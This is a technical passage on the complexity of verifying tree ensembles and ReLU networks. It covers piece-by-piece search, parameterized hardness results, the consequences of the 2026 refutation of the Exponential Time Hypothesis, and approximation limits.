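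Only the inputs that can vary within S count towards d. If a lender asks whether changing only an applicant's recorded race could alter the decision, d is 1, even if the model has hundreds of inputs. Chen and colleagues use such queries to look for unimportant features. On images of handwritten digits, for example, they let one pixel vary and keep the others fixed.

### Halving the exponent for ensembles

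The maximum can be found without listing every box. Each input x lies in exactly K leaf boxes, one per tree. If each box is weighted by its leaf's value, these K weights add up to f(x), so maximising f means finding a point whose boxes have the largest total weight. This is the weighted depth problem in computational geometry. *Klee's Measure Problem Made Easy* (Chan, 2013) solves it for n boxes in O(n^(d/2)) time for any fixed d ≥ 3. An ensemble has n = Km leaves, so the exponent falls from d to d/2.

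Chan's algorithm cuts the space into smaller and smaller cells and simplifies what is left in each. Inside a small cell, many boxes restrict only one input, because the cell already lies within their range for every other input. The weight these boxes contribute depends on that input alone, so the algorithm adds their weights into one step function per input. If no other boxes remain, it can maximise each step function separately and combine the results.

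Every box that does remain restricts at least two inputs within the cell, so it has a face there along which two of its limits meet. The algorithm cuts the cell so that a weighted count N of these faces falls by a factor of 2^(2/d) in each half. Simplifying a cell takes time proportional to N, which gives the recurrence

T(N) ≤ 2T(N/2^(2/d)) + O(N).

The number of cells doubles each time N shrinks by a factor of 2^(2/d), so shrinking N to a constant produces about N^(d/2) cells, where N is the original value. For two inputs, the same recurrence gives O(N log N).

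For the ensemble of 100 trees and four inputs, n^(d/2) is about 4 × 10⁷, compared with 6 × 10¹² grid cells. With ten inputs, it is still about 10¹⁹. Both figures ignore constant factors. *Combinatorial Designs Meet Hypercliques* (Gorbachev and Künnemann, 2023) explains that the exponent is unlikely to be reduced further if a standard conjecture about finding the heaviest clique in a graph is true.

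### Listing a network's pieces layer by layer

In a network with one hidden layer, every unit has one straight boundary, the hyperplane on which z = 0. (A hyperplane is a point on a line, a line in a plane, a plane in three-dimensional space, and so on.) The number of cells into which n hyperplanes can cut d-dimensional space is at most

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d),

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from n. To see why, add the hyperplanes one at a time. A new hyperplane splits only the cells it passes through. The number of those cells equals the number of parts into which the earlier hyperplanes cut the new one, which is the same counting problem with one dimension fewer. For fixed d, the sum grows like nᵈ. A hundred lines cut the plane into at most 5,051 cells. With ten inputs, a hundred units can produce about 2 × 10¹³ cells, which is too many to list but far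 below the 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, conceivable activation patterns.

In 2020 Ferlez and Shoukry used this count in *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* to prove that, for a fixed number of inputs, verifying a network with one hidden layer takes time polynomial in the number of units. Their algorithm lists the cells and, on each one, solves an LP for every condition on the output. They extended the result to two-level lattice networks, which compute several linear functions of the input, take the minimum within each of several groups, and output the largest of these minima. For these networks, the hyperplanes that divide the input space into cells are those where two of the linear functions are equal. The order of the linear functions doesn't change within a cell, so each minimum and maximum always selects the same function and the output is linear.

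In a general deep network, the boundaries of later units bend, so one set of hyperplanes is not enough. Froese and colleagues, in their work on parameterized hardness, go through the network one layer at a time:

1. Start with a single region, the whole input space.
2. Within each current region, z is a linear function of x for every unit in the next hidden layer. List the cells into which the hyperplanes z = 0 cut the space.
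3. Intersect each cell with the region and use an LP to check whether the result has full dimension. If it does, keep it as a new region, together with the linear formulas for the layer after that.
4. After the last hidden layer, use an LP to maximise the output over the part of each region that lies in S.

The search can skip flat regions because the network is continuous and the full-dimensional regions, with their boundaries, cover the whole space. Each layer splits each region into O(wᵈ) new ones. After ℓ−1 hidden layers there are O(w^((ℓ−1)d)) regions, and the running time is w^((ℓ−1)d) times a polynomial in the size of the query.

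In the earlier example with a bent boundary, the first layer's two lines make four regions and the second-layer unit's boundary splits three of them, so the algorithm ends with seven.

Step 2 can waste time on cells that lie outside the current region. Other algorithms start in one region and repeatedly cross a face into a neighbouring one. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, list several such algorithms. They also prove that computing in advance exactly how many regions a search will have to visit is #P-hard, even with one hidden layer. This means it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a 3-SAT formula. The result lets the number of inputs grow; for fixed d and fixed depth, the layer-by-layer algorithm counts the regions in polynomial time.

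### The cost of a piece and the number of pieces

Testing a piece takes less computation for an ensemble than for a network. To add a leaf to a partial leaf tuple, a program takes the larger of two left ends and the smaller of two right ends for each input, and adds one number to the output. A region of a network can have (ℓ−1)w inequalities, each involving all d inputs, and a program must solve an LP to find out whether the region is empty or where its best point lies. The number of arithmetic steps in such an LP need not depend on how many digits the weights have, because OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming in November 2026, as Sophie Huiberts reported that month in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*. The problem was still open when Natura (2026) wrote about it in February.

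Either model can have fewer pieces. In the triangle example, the ensemble has eight boxes. The network's boundaries are the planes x₁ = x₂, x₁ = x₃ and x₂ = x₃. These planes all contain the line x₁ = x₂ = x₃, so they cut space into only six cells, one for each ordering of the inputs, although three planes can make up to eight.

For larger graphs in which an edge joins every two nodes, the network soon has more pieces than the ensemble:

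| Nodes | Boxes of the ensemble (2ⁿ) | Orderings for the network (n!) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 6 |
| 4 | 16 | 24 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 3,628,800 |

These counts leave out ties. If x₁ = x₂, both units for that edge are inactive, which is a separate activation pattern, so the triangle network has 13 patterns when ties are included. Stargalla and colleagues found six definitions of a linear region in the literature, which can give six different counts for the same network. An algorithm that computes only the maximum can ignore the patterns with ties, because those points already lie on the boundaries of the six full-dimensional regions.

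### One input

When only one input varies, an ensemble is easy to search however many trees it has. Each tree is a step function, so the ensemble changes value at no more than K(m − 1) thresholds. A program can sort the thresholds, add up the leaf values that apply below the lowest one, and then update the sum at each threshold in increasing order. This takes O(Km log(Km)) time. In the two-tree example with x₂ fixed at 2, the sum starts at 2, falls to 1 after x₁ = 1, and rises to 4 after x₁ = 2.

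A network with one hidden layer is just as easy. Each unit changes slope at no more than one point, so w units divide the line into at most w + 1 intervals, and sorting those points is enough to find the intervals. But with more layers, the number of intervals can grow exponentially.

Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, builds such a network from a function that folds the interval from 0 to 1 in half. On that interval it needs two hidden units:

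T(x) = 2·max(0, x) − 4·max(0, x − ½).

The output of T rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½, and falls back to 0 as x goes from ½ to 1. If this output becomes the input to a second copy of T, that input runs from 0 to 1 and back again, so the second copy traces its whole graph twice. The result has four linear pieces, with peaks at ¼ and ¾. Each further copy doubles the number of pieces. An input of 0.3 becomes 0.6 after one copy, 0.8 after two and 0.4 after three.

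A network with k folds has k hidden layers of two units each and 2ᵏ pieces. Thirty folds take 60 hidden units and give more than a billion pieces on a single line. The 2016 follow-up, *Benefits of depth in neural networks*, also covers wider layers. If the repeated function is a zigzag with t peaks, k copies in a row have (2t)ᵏ pieces. Each zigzag takes 2t hidden units, so with w = 2t and ℓ − 1 = k, the network has w^(ℓ−1) pieces. This matches the upper bound w^((ℓ−1)d) for one input (d = 1), up to the constant factors in each layer.

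The difference between the models arises because an ensemble adds its trees together, while a deep network composes its layers. Telgarsky proves that the sum of two piecewise-linear functions on a line, one with p pieces and the other with q, has at most p + q pieces, while feeding one into the other can give pq. The bound on sums also holds for step functions, so on a line an ensemble's number of pieces grows no faster than its number of thresholds.

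This makes ensembles easy to search relative to their size, but they may need to be much larger than a network to make the same decisions. At the 2ᵏ points 0, 1/2ᵏ, 2/2ᵏ, …, 1 − 1/2ᵏ, the folding network outputs 0 and 1 alternately. An ensemble that separates the zeros from the ones at all these points must have a threshold between every two neighbours, which requires 2ᵏ − 1 thresholds, or over a billion for thirty folds. Ferlez and Shoukry note the same trade-off for two-level lattice networks, which would also need exponentially many units to reproduce certain deep networks.

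Depth alone doesn't guarantee so many pieces. The folding network relies on steep slopes, which reach 2ᵏ after k folds. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) considers multiplying T by ½ or less. The output then never exceeds ½, so the next copy uses only its rising half. Composing any number of these copies therefore gives a single triangle with two pieces.

A question can also be easy when the network has many pieces. Each fold maps the interval from 0 to 1 onto itself, so the folding network's maximum on that interval is 1, and we can see this without listing the pieces. Froese and colleagues give a more general example, which is deciding whether a network with one input can output every real number. Far from the origin, the constants in the network change its output by only a bounded amount, so we can set them all to 0 and evaluate the resulting network at 1 and −1. The original network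 reaches every real number exactly when these two outputs are non-zero and have opposite signs. Verification queries probably have no comparable shortcut, because Froese and colleagues prove that they are NP-hard even for a single input when depth is unlimited.

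## Whether piece-by-piece search can be beaten

The layer-by-layer search through a network takes about w^((ℓ−1)d) steps, and Chan's algorithm searches an ensemble in about (Km)^(d/2). In both bounds, each extra input raises the exponent. For a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units, one more input multiplies the bound by 1,000. There is strong evidence that neither model has an algorithm in which the exponent on the model's size stays fixed as d grows. An example would be an algorithm that took 2ᵈ·w³ steps, where one more input would only double the time. It is less clear whether the exponent could grow more slowly than d, because the conjecture that seemed to rule this out was disproved in October 2026.

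### Cliques and fixed-parameter tractability

A problem is fixed-parameter tractable (FPT) in a parameter k if some algorithm solves it in time f(k)·Nᶜ, where N is the input length, c is a constant that does not depend on k, and f can be any computable function, even one that grows very fast.

*Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (Molter, 2026) illustrates the idea with two graph problems. Vertex Cover is the problem of deciding whether some k nodes of a graph touch every edge. The search picks an edge that no chosen node touches yet. Any solution must contain at least one of the edge's two ends, so the search tries both. It stops after k choices, so it has at most 2ᵏ branches, and the problem is FPT.

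Clique is the problem of deciding whether a graph with n nodes contains k nodes that are all connected to each other. Trying every set of k nodes takes about nᵏ steps. Fast matrix multiplication reduces this to about n^(3k/4) when k is divisible by 3, based on figures in *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (Fischer, 2026). For k = 12, that reduces n¹² to n⁹, but the exponent still grows with k. Most researchers believe that this growth is unavoidable and that Clique is not FPT.

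This conjecture is usually called FPT ≠ W[1]. The class W[1] contains the problems that reduce to Clique by a parameterized reduction, which must keep the new parameter below some function of the old one. The Max-Cut reductions do not show that verification is hard in d, because they use one input per node, so d grows with the graph. Showing this requires a network whose number of inputs depends only on k.

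W[1] is the first level of the W-hierarchy. Each level corresponds to a question about Boolean circuits: can the circuit output 1 when exactly k of its inputs are 1? For W[t], the circuits have bounded depth, and every path from an input to the output meets at most t gates with more than two inputs. W[P] drops both limits. The classes satisfy

FPT ⊆ W[1] ⊆ W[2] ⊆ … ⊆ W[P] ⊆ XP,

where XP contains the problems that take polynomial time for every fixed k. The layer-by-layer search puts verification of networks with a fixed number of layers in XP for the parameter d. FPT is provably smaller than XP, so at least one of these inclusions is strict, and most researchers expect all of them to be.

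A problem can have many pieces without being hard in this sense. In a 2024 paper, Froese and colleagues studied the problem of deciding whether a single ReLU layer maps two different inputs to the same output. The obvious method checks up to wᵈ cells, but they found an algorithm whose running time is (d+1)ᵈ times a polynomial, so the problem is FPT. Whether verification has a similar algorithm remained open until the 2026 work on parameterized hardness.

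### From a coloured graph to one hidden layer

Froese and colleagues start from Multicoloured Clique, which is also W[1]-hard. In this problem, each node of a graph has one of k colours, and the task is to decide whether the graph contains a clique with one node of each colour. Their network has one input x_c for each colour c, and its value is meant to represent the chosen node of that colour.

1. Give every node a different positive whole number as its label, chosen so that no two pairs of labels have the same sum. Mathematicians call such a set of numbers a Sidon set.
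2. For each node of colour c with label a, add three hidden units that together compute max(0, 8(x_c − a) + 1) − max(0, 16(x_c − a)) + max(0, 8(x_c − a) − 1). This is a spike. It equals 1 at x_c = a, falls to 0 at a distance of ⅛, and stays 0 from there on.
3. For each edge between a node of colour r with label a and a node of colour s with label b, add a similar spike in the sum x_r + x_s. It equals 1 where the sum is a + b and reaches 0 at a distance of ¼.
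4. Add up all the spikes to get the output f(x).

If the graph has a clique with one node of each colour, setting the inputs to the labels of its nodes gives an output of k + k(k−1)/2, with 1 from each of the k colours and 1 from each of the k(k−1)/2 pairs of colours. Without such a clique, the output never exceeds k + k(k−1)/2 − 1.

Suppose a graph has three colours with two nodes each. The first colour has labels 1 and 2, the second 4 and 8, and the third 13 and 21. The edges are 1–4, 1–13, 4–13 and 2–8. The network has 3 × (6 + 4) = 30 hidden units. At (1, 4, 13) it outputs 3 + 3 = 6, the highest possible value, because those nodes form a clique. At (2, 8, 13) it outputs 3 + 1 = 4, because only one of the three pairs is an edge.

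The labels need distinct sums because a unit in the first hidden layer receives only a single weighted sum of the inputs. The units for an edge respond to x_r + x_s, not to x_r and x_s separately. Suppose the first colour had labels 1 and 2 and the second had labels 3 and 4. The pairs (1, 4) and (2, 3) both add up to 5, so an edge between 1 and 4 would also produce a spike for (2, 3), and the network would count an edge that isn't there. In a Sidon set, the sum identifies the pair. A greedy procedure finds suitable labels by starting at 1 and repeatedly adding the smallest number that creates no repeated sum, which gives 1, 2, 4, 8, 13, 21 and so on. The nth label is at most about n³, so the labels stay short.

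The spikes are narrow enough that the argument also covers inputs that aren't whole numbers. Suppose f(x) exceeds k + k(k−1)/2 − 1. Each colour and each pair of colours contributes at most 1, so every contribution must be positive. Each x_c therefore lies within ⅛ of some node's label. For any two colours, the sum of the inputs lies within ¼ of the sum of the two nodes' labels and, because the pair's contribution is positive, within ¼ of the sum for some edge. Different sums are at least 1 apart, so the two sums are equal and the edge joins these two nodes. This holds for every pair of colours, so the nodes form a clique.

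The network has d = k inputs regardless of the graph's size, so verification is W[1]-hard in d even with one hidden layer. An algorithm with running time f(d)·Nᶜ would make Clique fixed-parameter tractable.

Froese and colleagues also remove the constants from the network. They add an input y and multiply every constant in the hidden layer by y and the output constant by |y|. The network is unchanged at y = 1 and outputs 0 at y = 0. The weighted sums in each spike satisfy z₁ − z₂ + z₃ = 0, so reversing the sign of every input, including y, leaves the spike the same, and negative values of y need no separate treatment. By the earlier argument for networks without constants, the query therefore stays W[1]-hard in d on a tiny ball around the origin.

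For such networks, the query is also a geometric problem about zonotopes. A zonotope is the set of all points formed by taking one point from each of several line segments and adding them. Each unit can be scaled so that its output weight is 1 or −1, and its weight vector then defines a segment from the origin. The segments for units with output weight 1 add up to one zonotope, and the remaining segments add up to a second. For any direction x, each group's total output is how far its zonotope extends in that direction. The network is therefore positive somewhere exactly when the first zonotope is not contained in the second, so testing containment is also hard with respect to the dimension.

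### What depth adds

Froese and colleagues prove that verifying networks with ℓ layers is W[ℓ−1]-hard in d for every fixed ℓ ≥ 2, so the lower bound rises one level in the W-hierarchy with each added layer. The proof is easier for deeper networks because a second hidden layer can combine the results of the first.

Hitting Set, a standard W[2]-hard problem, shows how this works with two hidden layers. Given q groups of people, the problem is to decide whether k people can be chosen so that every group contains at least one of them. The network again has k inputs, each meant to hold the number of a chosen person. The first hidden layer has a spike for each pair of an input and a person. For each group, let T be the sum of its members' spikes. The second hidden layer computes max(0, T) − max(0, T − 1), which is T capped at 1. The output adds these q values and subtracts q − 1, so it can be positive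 only if every group has a positive value. No Sidon set is needed, since every spike depends on only one input.

Each further hidden layer can evaluate another level of "and" or "or", and the number of levels determines the class. W[2]-hardness is stronger evidence of intractability than W[1]-hardness, because an FPT algorithm for Clique would make W[1] equal FPT, but the W[2]-hard problems might still be intractable.

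If depth is unlimited, a single input can carry all k choices as the digits of one number. Suppose there are ten people, numbered 0 to 9, and k = 3. The input 472 then stands for persons 4, 7 and 2. The first hidden layer compares the input with 100, 200, …, 900. Four of these comparisons give 1, so the first digit is 4, and subtracting 400 leaves 72. The next layer extracts the 7 in the same way. A comparison with a number c uses two units,

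max(0, 2(x − c) + 1) − max(0, 2(x − c)),

and rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from c − ½ to c. Inputs between whole numbers can therefore produce fractional digits. They do no harm, because the layers that follow give a positive output for some real-valued digits only if the original problem has a solution.

This proves that verification is NP-hard for d = 1. So when depth is unlimited, no algorithm runs in polynomial time for every fixed number of inputs unless P = NP. With a single input, the problem is also W[t]-hard in the number of layers for every t. The construction can instead spread the k choices over d inputs, and then it needs about k/d layers to unpack the digits. More inputs can therefore make up for fewer layers, and vice versa, as the exponent (ℓ−1)d of the layer-by-layer search suggests.

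### A clique hidden in trees

The shorter argument for ensembles also uses one input per colour, with the nodes of each colour numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. An input of at most 1.5 selects node 1, an input above 1.5 and up to 2.5 selects node 2, and so on. Each pair of colours has one tree, which compares the first colour's input with these thresholds until it finds the selected node, then does the same for the second. The leaf it reaches returns 1 if an edge joins the two selected nodes and 0 otherwise.

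The trees' outputs sum to the number of edges among the k selected nodes. This sum reaches k(k−1)/2 exactly when they form a clique. In the six-node example, three trees with four leaves each return 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 for the clique. Their sum is 1 for the nodes that the network identified as 2, 8 and 13.

This ensemble has d = k inputs and K = k(k−1)/2 trees. Verification of ensembles is therefore W[1]-hard in d and K together, so no algorithm solves it in f(d, K)·Nᶜ time unless FPT = W[1]. The trees can be large, since each has a leaf for every pair of nodes of its two colours. The problem remains hard with small trees if there are many of them. One can replace each lookup table with one tree per edge, which returns 1 if the inputs select both ends of that edge. Each such tree needs at most four comparisons and five leaves.

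| Quantities that stay small | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| inputs d and trees K | W[1]-hard |
| inputs d and leaves per tree m | W[1]-hard, even for m = 5 |
| trees K and leaves per tree m | FPT, since there are at most mᴷ leaf tuples |

Trees don't need Sidon sets because they compare inputs one at a time, so a tree has determined both nodes separately by the time an input reaches a leaf. Trees don't need spikes for the nodes either, because every real number falls into one of the intervals and so selects a node.

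The number of trees can fall to k, one per colour, if the ensemble may have many inputs. The construction adds an input y for every two nodes of different colours that do not share an edge. One of the two nodes requires y ≤ ½ and the other requires y > ½. Each tree finds the selected node of its colour, checks the added inputs that belong to that node, and returns 1 if all the node's requirements hold. All k trees can return 1 together exactly when no two selected nodes have conflicting requirements, which means that the selected nodes form a clique.

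Depth has no comparable effect on ensembles. However deep a tree is, it only compares the original inputs with thresholds, whereas a network's later layers work on numbers computed by earlier layers, so it can extract digits from a single input. With d = 1, sorting the thresholds still answers any query about an ensemble in polynomial time, so the problem that is NP-hard for networks with one input is not NP-hard for ensembles unless P = NP.

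### Running times after the Exponential Time Hypothesis

If FPT ≠ W[1], W[1]-hardness implies that the exponent of N must grow with d, but it doesn't determine how fast. A running time of N^√d would still be possible, which for d = 100 inputs means N¹⁰ instead of N¹⁰⁰. Pilipczuk (2017) observes in *ETH and SETH lower bounds* that FPT ≠ W[1] seems too weak an assumption to separate n^√k from nᵏ.

To rule out such savings, researchers used the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed in 1999. Under the ETH, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(cn) time. This implies that no algorithm solves Clique in time f(k)·n^o(k), where o(k) stands for anything that grows more slowly than k. The network of Froese and colleagues has one input per colour, so the same limit applies to verification with d in place of k, which is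 why they called enumeration "essentially optimal". Under the ETH, the tree constructions also rule out N^o(d) time for ensembles, through the version with k inputs, and N^o(K) time, through the version with k trees.

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI released an algorithm that refutes the ETH. It solves 3-SAT in time 2^O(n log log n/√log n), apart from a polynomial factor. The exponent grows only slightly more slowly than n. With base-2 logarithms and a constant factor of 1, the exponent is about 967,000 for a million variables. Anthropic found such an algorithm independently. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reports an 18-page elementary proof by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass.

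The algorithm makes no practical difference, because it could only beat exhaustive search on formulas too large for any computer to store. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the algorithm's parameters that it is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses.

The theory of verification does change, because some of its results assumed the ETH:

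| Claim about networks | Assumption | Since October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No polynomial-time algorithm for d = 1 and unlimited depth | P ≠ NP | stands |
| No f(d)·Nᶜ algorithm, even for one hidden layer | FPT ≠ W[1] | stands |
| No f(d)·N^o(d) algorithm for fixed depth | ETH | has lost its support |
| No f(ℓ)·N^o(ℓ) algorithm for fixed d | ETH | has lost its support |

Nobody has shown that the last two claims are false. Lance Fortnow wrote on the blog Computational Complexity that the failure of the ETH "doesn't mean their implications are false", referring to both the ETH and a stronger version of it. A faster algorithm for 3-SAT does not automatically give a faster one for Clique, because the old limit relies on a reduction from 3-SAT to Clique, and transferring the speedup would need a reduction from Clique to 3-SAT.

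The W-hardness proofs don't depend on the ETH, but the ETH implies FPT ≠ W[1] and so was one reason to believe it. Molter describes a class, M[1], that lies between FPT and W[1] and differs from FPT if and only if a particular version of the ETH holds. The new algorithms refute that version as well, so M[1] equals FPT. W[1] could still be larger than FPT, and proving that it isn't would require an FPT algorithm for Clique.

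Molter reports that Stefan Szeider has proposed a new assumption to replace the lost one. It concerns graphs whose nodes are arranged in k rows of k, where the task is to find a clique with one node from each row. Exhaustive search tries kᵏ = 2^(k log k) combinations, and the k×k Clique Hypothesis states that no algorithm takes only 2^o(k log k) time. If true, the hypothesis again rules out f(k)·n^o(k) time for Clique, which restores the limits for both models. It deserves to be taken seriously because the obvious ways to write the grid problem as a SAT formula produce clauses that are too long or too many variables for the new algorithms to refute it, but it has had little time to be tested.

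Even if the hypothesis is true, better algorithms could still reduce the exponent by a constant factor, and they have already done so for ensembles with few trees. Verifying such an ensemble amounts to finding a heavy K-clique, and Fischer notes that recent algorithms do this polynomially faster than exhaustive search. The bound mᴷ can therefore be improved for any fixed K of at least five.

The same advance removes the support that the heaviest-clique conjecture gave to Chan's exponent d/2. Fischer lists Klee's measure problem, which Chan's algorithm also solves, among the problems whose lower bounds no longer have a basis. On the ensembles with one tree per edge, Chan's algorithm takes about (n²)^(k/2) = nᵏ steps, while matrix multiplication finds the clique in about n^(3k/4), so at least these ensembles have a faster method.

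### Does a faster 3-SAT algorithm help?

For ensembles with small trees, it does. When S is a box, one can write the query as a formula in the following way:

- Each comparison xⱼ ≤ η becomes a true/false variable. Short clauses keep the comparisons consistent, so that xⱼ ≤ 1 implies xⱼ ≤ 2.
- Each tree node gets a variable that is true if the input reaches it.
- Each tree's output becomes a binary number. A digit is 1 if the input reaches a leaf with a 1 in that place.
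- Adders combine the K numbers, and a final circuit compares the total with t.

A standard conversion, given in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026), splits long clauses into clauses of three literals and increases the total length by only a constant factor. For the addition, each adder replaces three digits of equal place value with two, so the number of adders is at most the initial number of digits. Storing a running total after each tree would instead take about K log K variables, which is too many because the new algorithms' exponent would then exceed K. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) explains this obstacle for other problems.

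With adders, the formula's size is proportional to the number of leaves times the number of digits in a leaf value. If both the trees and the leaf values have bounded size, the formula has O(K) variables, and the new algorithms answer the query in 2^o(K) time, whereas enumeration takes up to mᴷ, which is exponential in K. The Max-Cut ensemble meets both conditions, because each tree has four leaves and the leaf values are 0 and 1.

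This advantage disappears for larger trees. A hundred trees with 64 leaves each have 64¹⁰⁰ = 2⁶⁰⁰ leaf tuples, but the formula may need 6,300 variables for the comparisons alone. The SAT algorithm would have to reduce the exponent more than tenfold to match enumeration.

The Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Stearns and Hunt proposed in 1990, also limits how much further the exponent for small trees can fall, if it is true. The hypothesis is that no algorithm can decide in 2^(L^(1−ε)) time whether a formula of length L is satisfiable, for any constant ε > 0. The new algorithms are too slow to refute it. Brunner and colleagues prove that this lower bound carries over to other problems through reductions of nearly linear size. One such reduction gives each clause of a 3-SAT formula a tree that returns 1 if the clause holds and 0 otherwise. If the hypothesis is true, no algorithm can therefore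 answer every query on an ensemble of K such trees in 2^O(K^(1−ε)) time, even with an extra polynomial factor.

The translation into a formula fails for networks because their units compute with real numbers. A formula would need variables for the digits of every input, and circuits to multiply those digits by the weights. If any input violates the property, one of polynomial length does, but a polynomial bound is too weak. If u hidden units lead to u² variables, an algorithm that is subexponential in u² can be slower than trying all 2ᵘ activation patterns. Using only one variable per unit, for whether it is active, also fails. In d dimensions, the smallest conflicting set of linear inequalities can contain d + 1 of them, so the clauses that exclude impossible patterns get longer as d grows, while the new algorithms need clauses of bounded length.

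A more basic obstacle is Subset Sum, which asks whether some of the whole numbers a₁, …, aₙ add up to a target B. A network with one hidden layer of 2n + 2 units can express it:

f(x) = Σ |xᵢ − ½| − |Σ aᵢxᵢ − B|.

On the unit box, f reaches n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1 and the selected numbers add up to B. For the numbers 3, 5 and 8 and the target 11, the input (1, 0, 1) reaches n/2 = 1.5. For the target 10, no selection adds up to 10, and the maximum is 1.375. In general, if there is no solution, f stays at least 1/a below n/2, where a is the largest of the numbers, so a verification query can determine whether a solution exists.

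An algorithm that answered network queries in 2^o(u) time, up to a polynomial factor, would therefore solve Subset Sum in 2^o(n) time. The refutation of the ETH does not provide such an algorithm. As Fortnow points out, the best methods for Subset Sum still take roughly 2^(n/2) time, because its reduction to 3-SAT creates too many variables. The same obstacle applies to ensembles if S can be any polyhedron. The encoding includes the inequality Σ aᵢxᵢ ≤ B in S and uses one two-leaf tree for each number, which returns aᵢ when xᵢ is close enough to 1.

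Some networks benefit from the faster algorithms. The Max-Cut network reaches its maximum at a point where every input is 0 or 1, and at such points it has the same value as the Max-Cut ensemble. The algorithms can therefore use the ensemble's formula to answer the network's query in time subexponential in the number of edges.

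## Approximate answers and random noise

The hardness proofs so far concern exact answers about models built to be difficult, but approximate answers are also NP-hard to find, and some hard networks stay hard after random noise has changed every weight. These results matter in practice because a bound within ten per cent of the true maximum might be good enough, and the weights of a trained network are not chosen to encode a formula exactly.

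### Approximating the maximum

An algorithm approximates the maximum within a factor C if it returns a number a with a ≤ max f ≤ C·a. Froese and colleagues proved in 2024 that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm does this for networks with one hidden layer, for any constant C. The proof uses the weighted-cut network described earlier, which outputs 0 at the origin. Its maximum over a ball around the origin is therefore either 0 or positive, and it is NP-hard to tell which. Since a is positive exactly when the maximum is positive, computing a would solve this NP-hard problem. The argument works for any C, even one that grows with the network. In later work on parameterized hardness, Froese and colleagues show that approximation within any factor is W[ℓ−1]-hard in the number of inputs.

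The same argument works for ensembles. The tree for edge {i, j} now returns that edge's weight, instead of 1, when inputs i and j lie on different sides of ½. The ensemble then outputs the weight of a cut, or 0 if all inputs lie on one side. The ensemble's maximum output is positive exactly when some cut has positive weight.

Allowing a fixed additive error instead of a multiplicative one doesn't make the problem easier either, because multiplying every leaf value or output weight by 1,000 turns a difference of 1 into a difference of 1,000.

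The proofs above rely on positive and negative terms that cancel, but approximation is also hard for tree ensembles with no negative leaf values. Johan Håstad proved in 2001 that it is NP-hard to tell satisfiable 3-SAT formulas from those in which no assignment satisfies much more than 7/8 of the clauses. If each clause becomes a tree that returns 1 when the clause holds and 0 otherwise, it is NP-hard to guarantee a fraction of the maximum noticeably above 7/8. Squaring the output of this ensemble of K trees gives the sum of all products Tⱼ(x)·Tₖ(x). Merging the two trees in each product into one gives an ensemble of K² trees and lowers the ratio from 7/8 to 49/64. Higher powers lower it below any positive constant, and the size stays polynomial for each fixed power. A ReLU network can't multiply in this way, but applying one more ReLU to the output of the weighted-cut network makes it non-negative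 everywhere and keeps it positive exactly where it was before.

### The 0.878 threshold

Some families do allow a good approximation. Both Max-Cut encodings have maximum M, the largest number of crossing edges. Putting each node in a random group makes half the edges cross on average, which already gives at least M/2. In 1995 Michel Goemans and David Williamson raised the guarantee to 0.878·M:

1. Give each node a vector of length 1 and maximise the sum of (1 − cos θ)/2 over all edges, where θ is the angle between the vectors at the two ends. This is a semidefinite program, which algorithms can solve to any desired accuracy in polynomial time. Its optimum is at least M, because two opposite vectors can represent the two groups.
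2. Cut the space with a random hyperplane through the origin, and put the nodes on each side into one group. An edge crosses with probability θ/π.
3. Compare θ/π with (1 − cos θ)/2. The ratio is lowest at an angle of about 134°, where it is 0.742/0.845, or about 0.878. The expected number of crossing edges is therefore at least 0.878 times the optimum of step 1.

For the triangle, the best vectors are 120° apart and the relaxed value is 3 × ¾ = 2.25. Every line through the origin that misses the vectors separates one of them from the other two, so the method always finds a cut of size 2, the true maximum.

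Håstad had shown that guaranteeing more than 16/17 of M, or about 0.941, is NP-hard. Whether a guarantee between 0.878 and 0.941 was possible depended on the unique games conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. In a unique game, every variable takes one of k labels and every constraint links two variables. For each label of one variable, exactly one label of the other meets the constraint. If all constraints can hold together, a solution is easy to find, because fixing one label determines the labels of all connected variables. Khot conjectured that, for every ε > 0 and enough labels, it is NP-hard to distinguish games in which a share 1 − ε of the constraints can hold together from games in which at most a share ε can.

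Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, reported on 7 October 2026 that OpenAI had released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture the day before, with a version formalised in the proof checker Lean. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, explains that, as a consequence, it is NP-hard to do even slightly better than semidefinite programming on a range of optimisation problems. Khot, Guy Kindler, Elchanan Mossel and Ryan O'Donnell had shown years earlier that the conjecture implies this for Max-Cut.

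For both encodings, a polynomial-time algorithm can find an input whose output is at least 0.878·M, and guaranteeing any larger fraction is NP-hard. It is also NP-hard to distinguish a model whose maximum is at least 84.4 per cent of the number of edges from one whose maximum is at most 74.3 per cent. Verification therefore remains NP-hard even if the verifier may give either answer when the maximum falls between these figures. The 0.878 threshold comes from Max-Cut rather than from the two kinds of model, since the ensembles built from powers allow no constant-factor approximation.

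### Approximating the smallest perturbation

*Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) shows that the minimal adversarial perturbation is hard to approximate when measured by the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes to the inputs. The proof uses Set Cover, the problem of finding the fewest sets in a list that together contain all n elements. It encodes this problem as a network with one input per set, where every input starts at 0. The output is positive only if each element belongs to some set whose input exceeds a fixed threshold. The smallest perturbation therefore equals that threshold times the size of the smallest cover. For large n, it is NP-hard to approximate Set Cover within a factor of 0.99 ln n, so the same holds for the smallest perturbation. This factor is about 6.8 for 1,000 elements.

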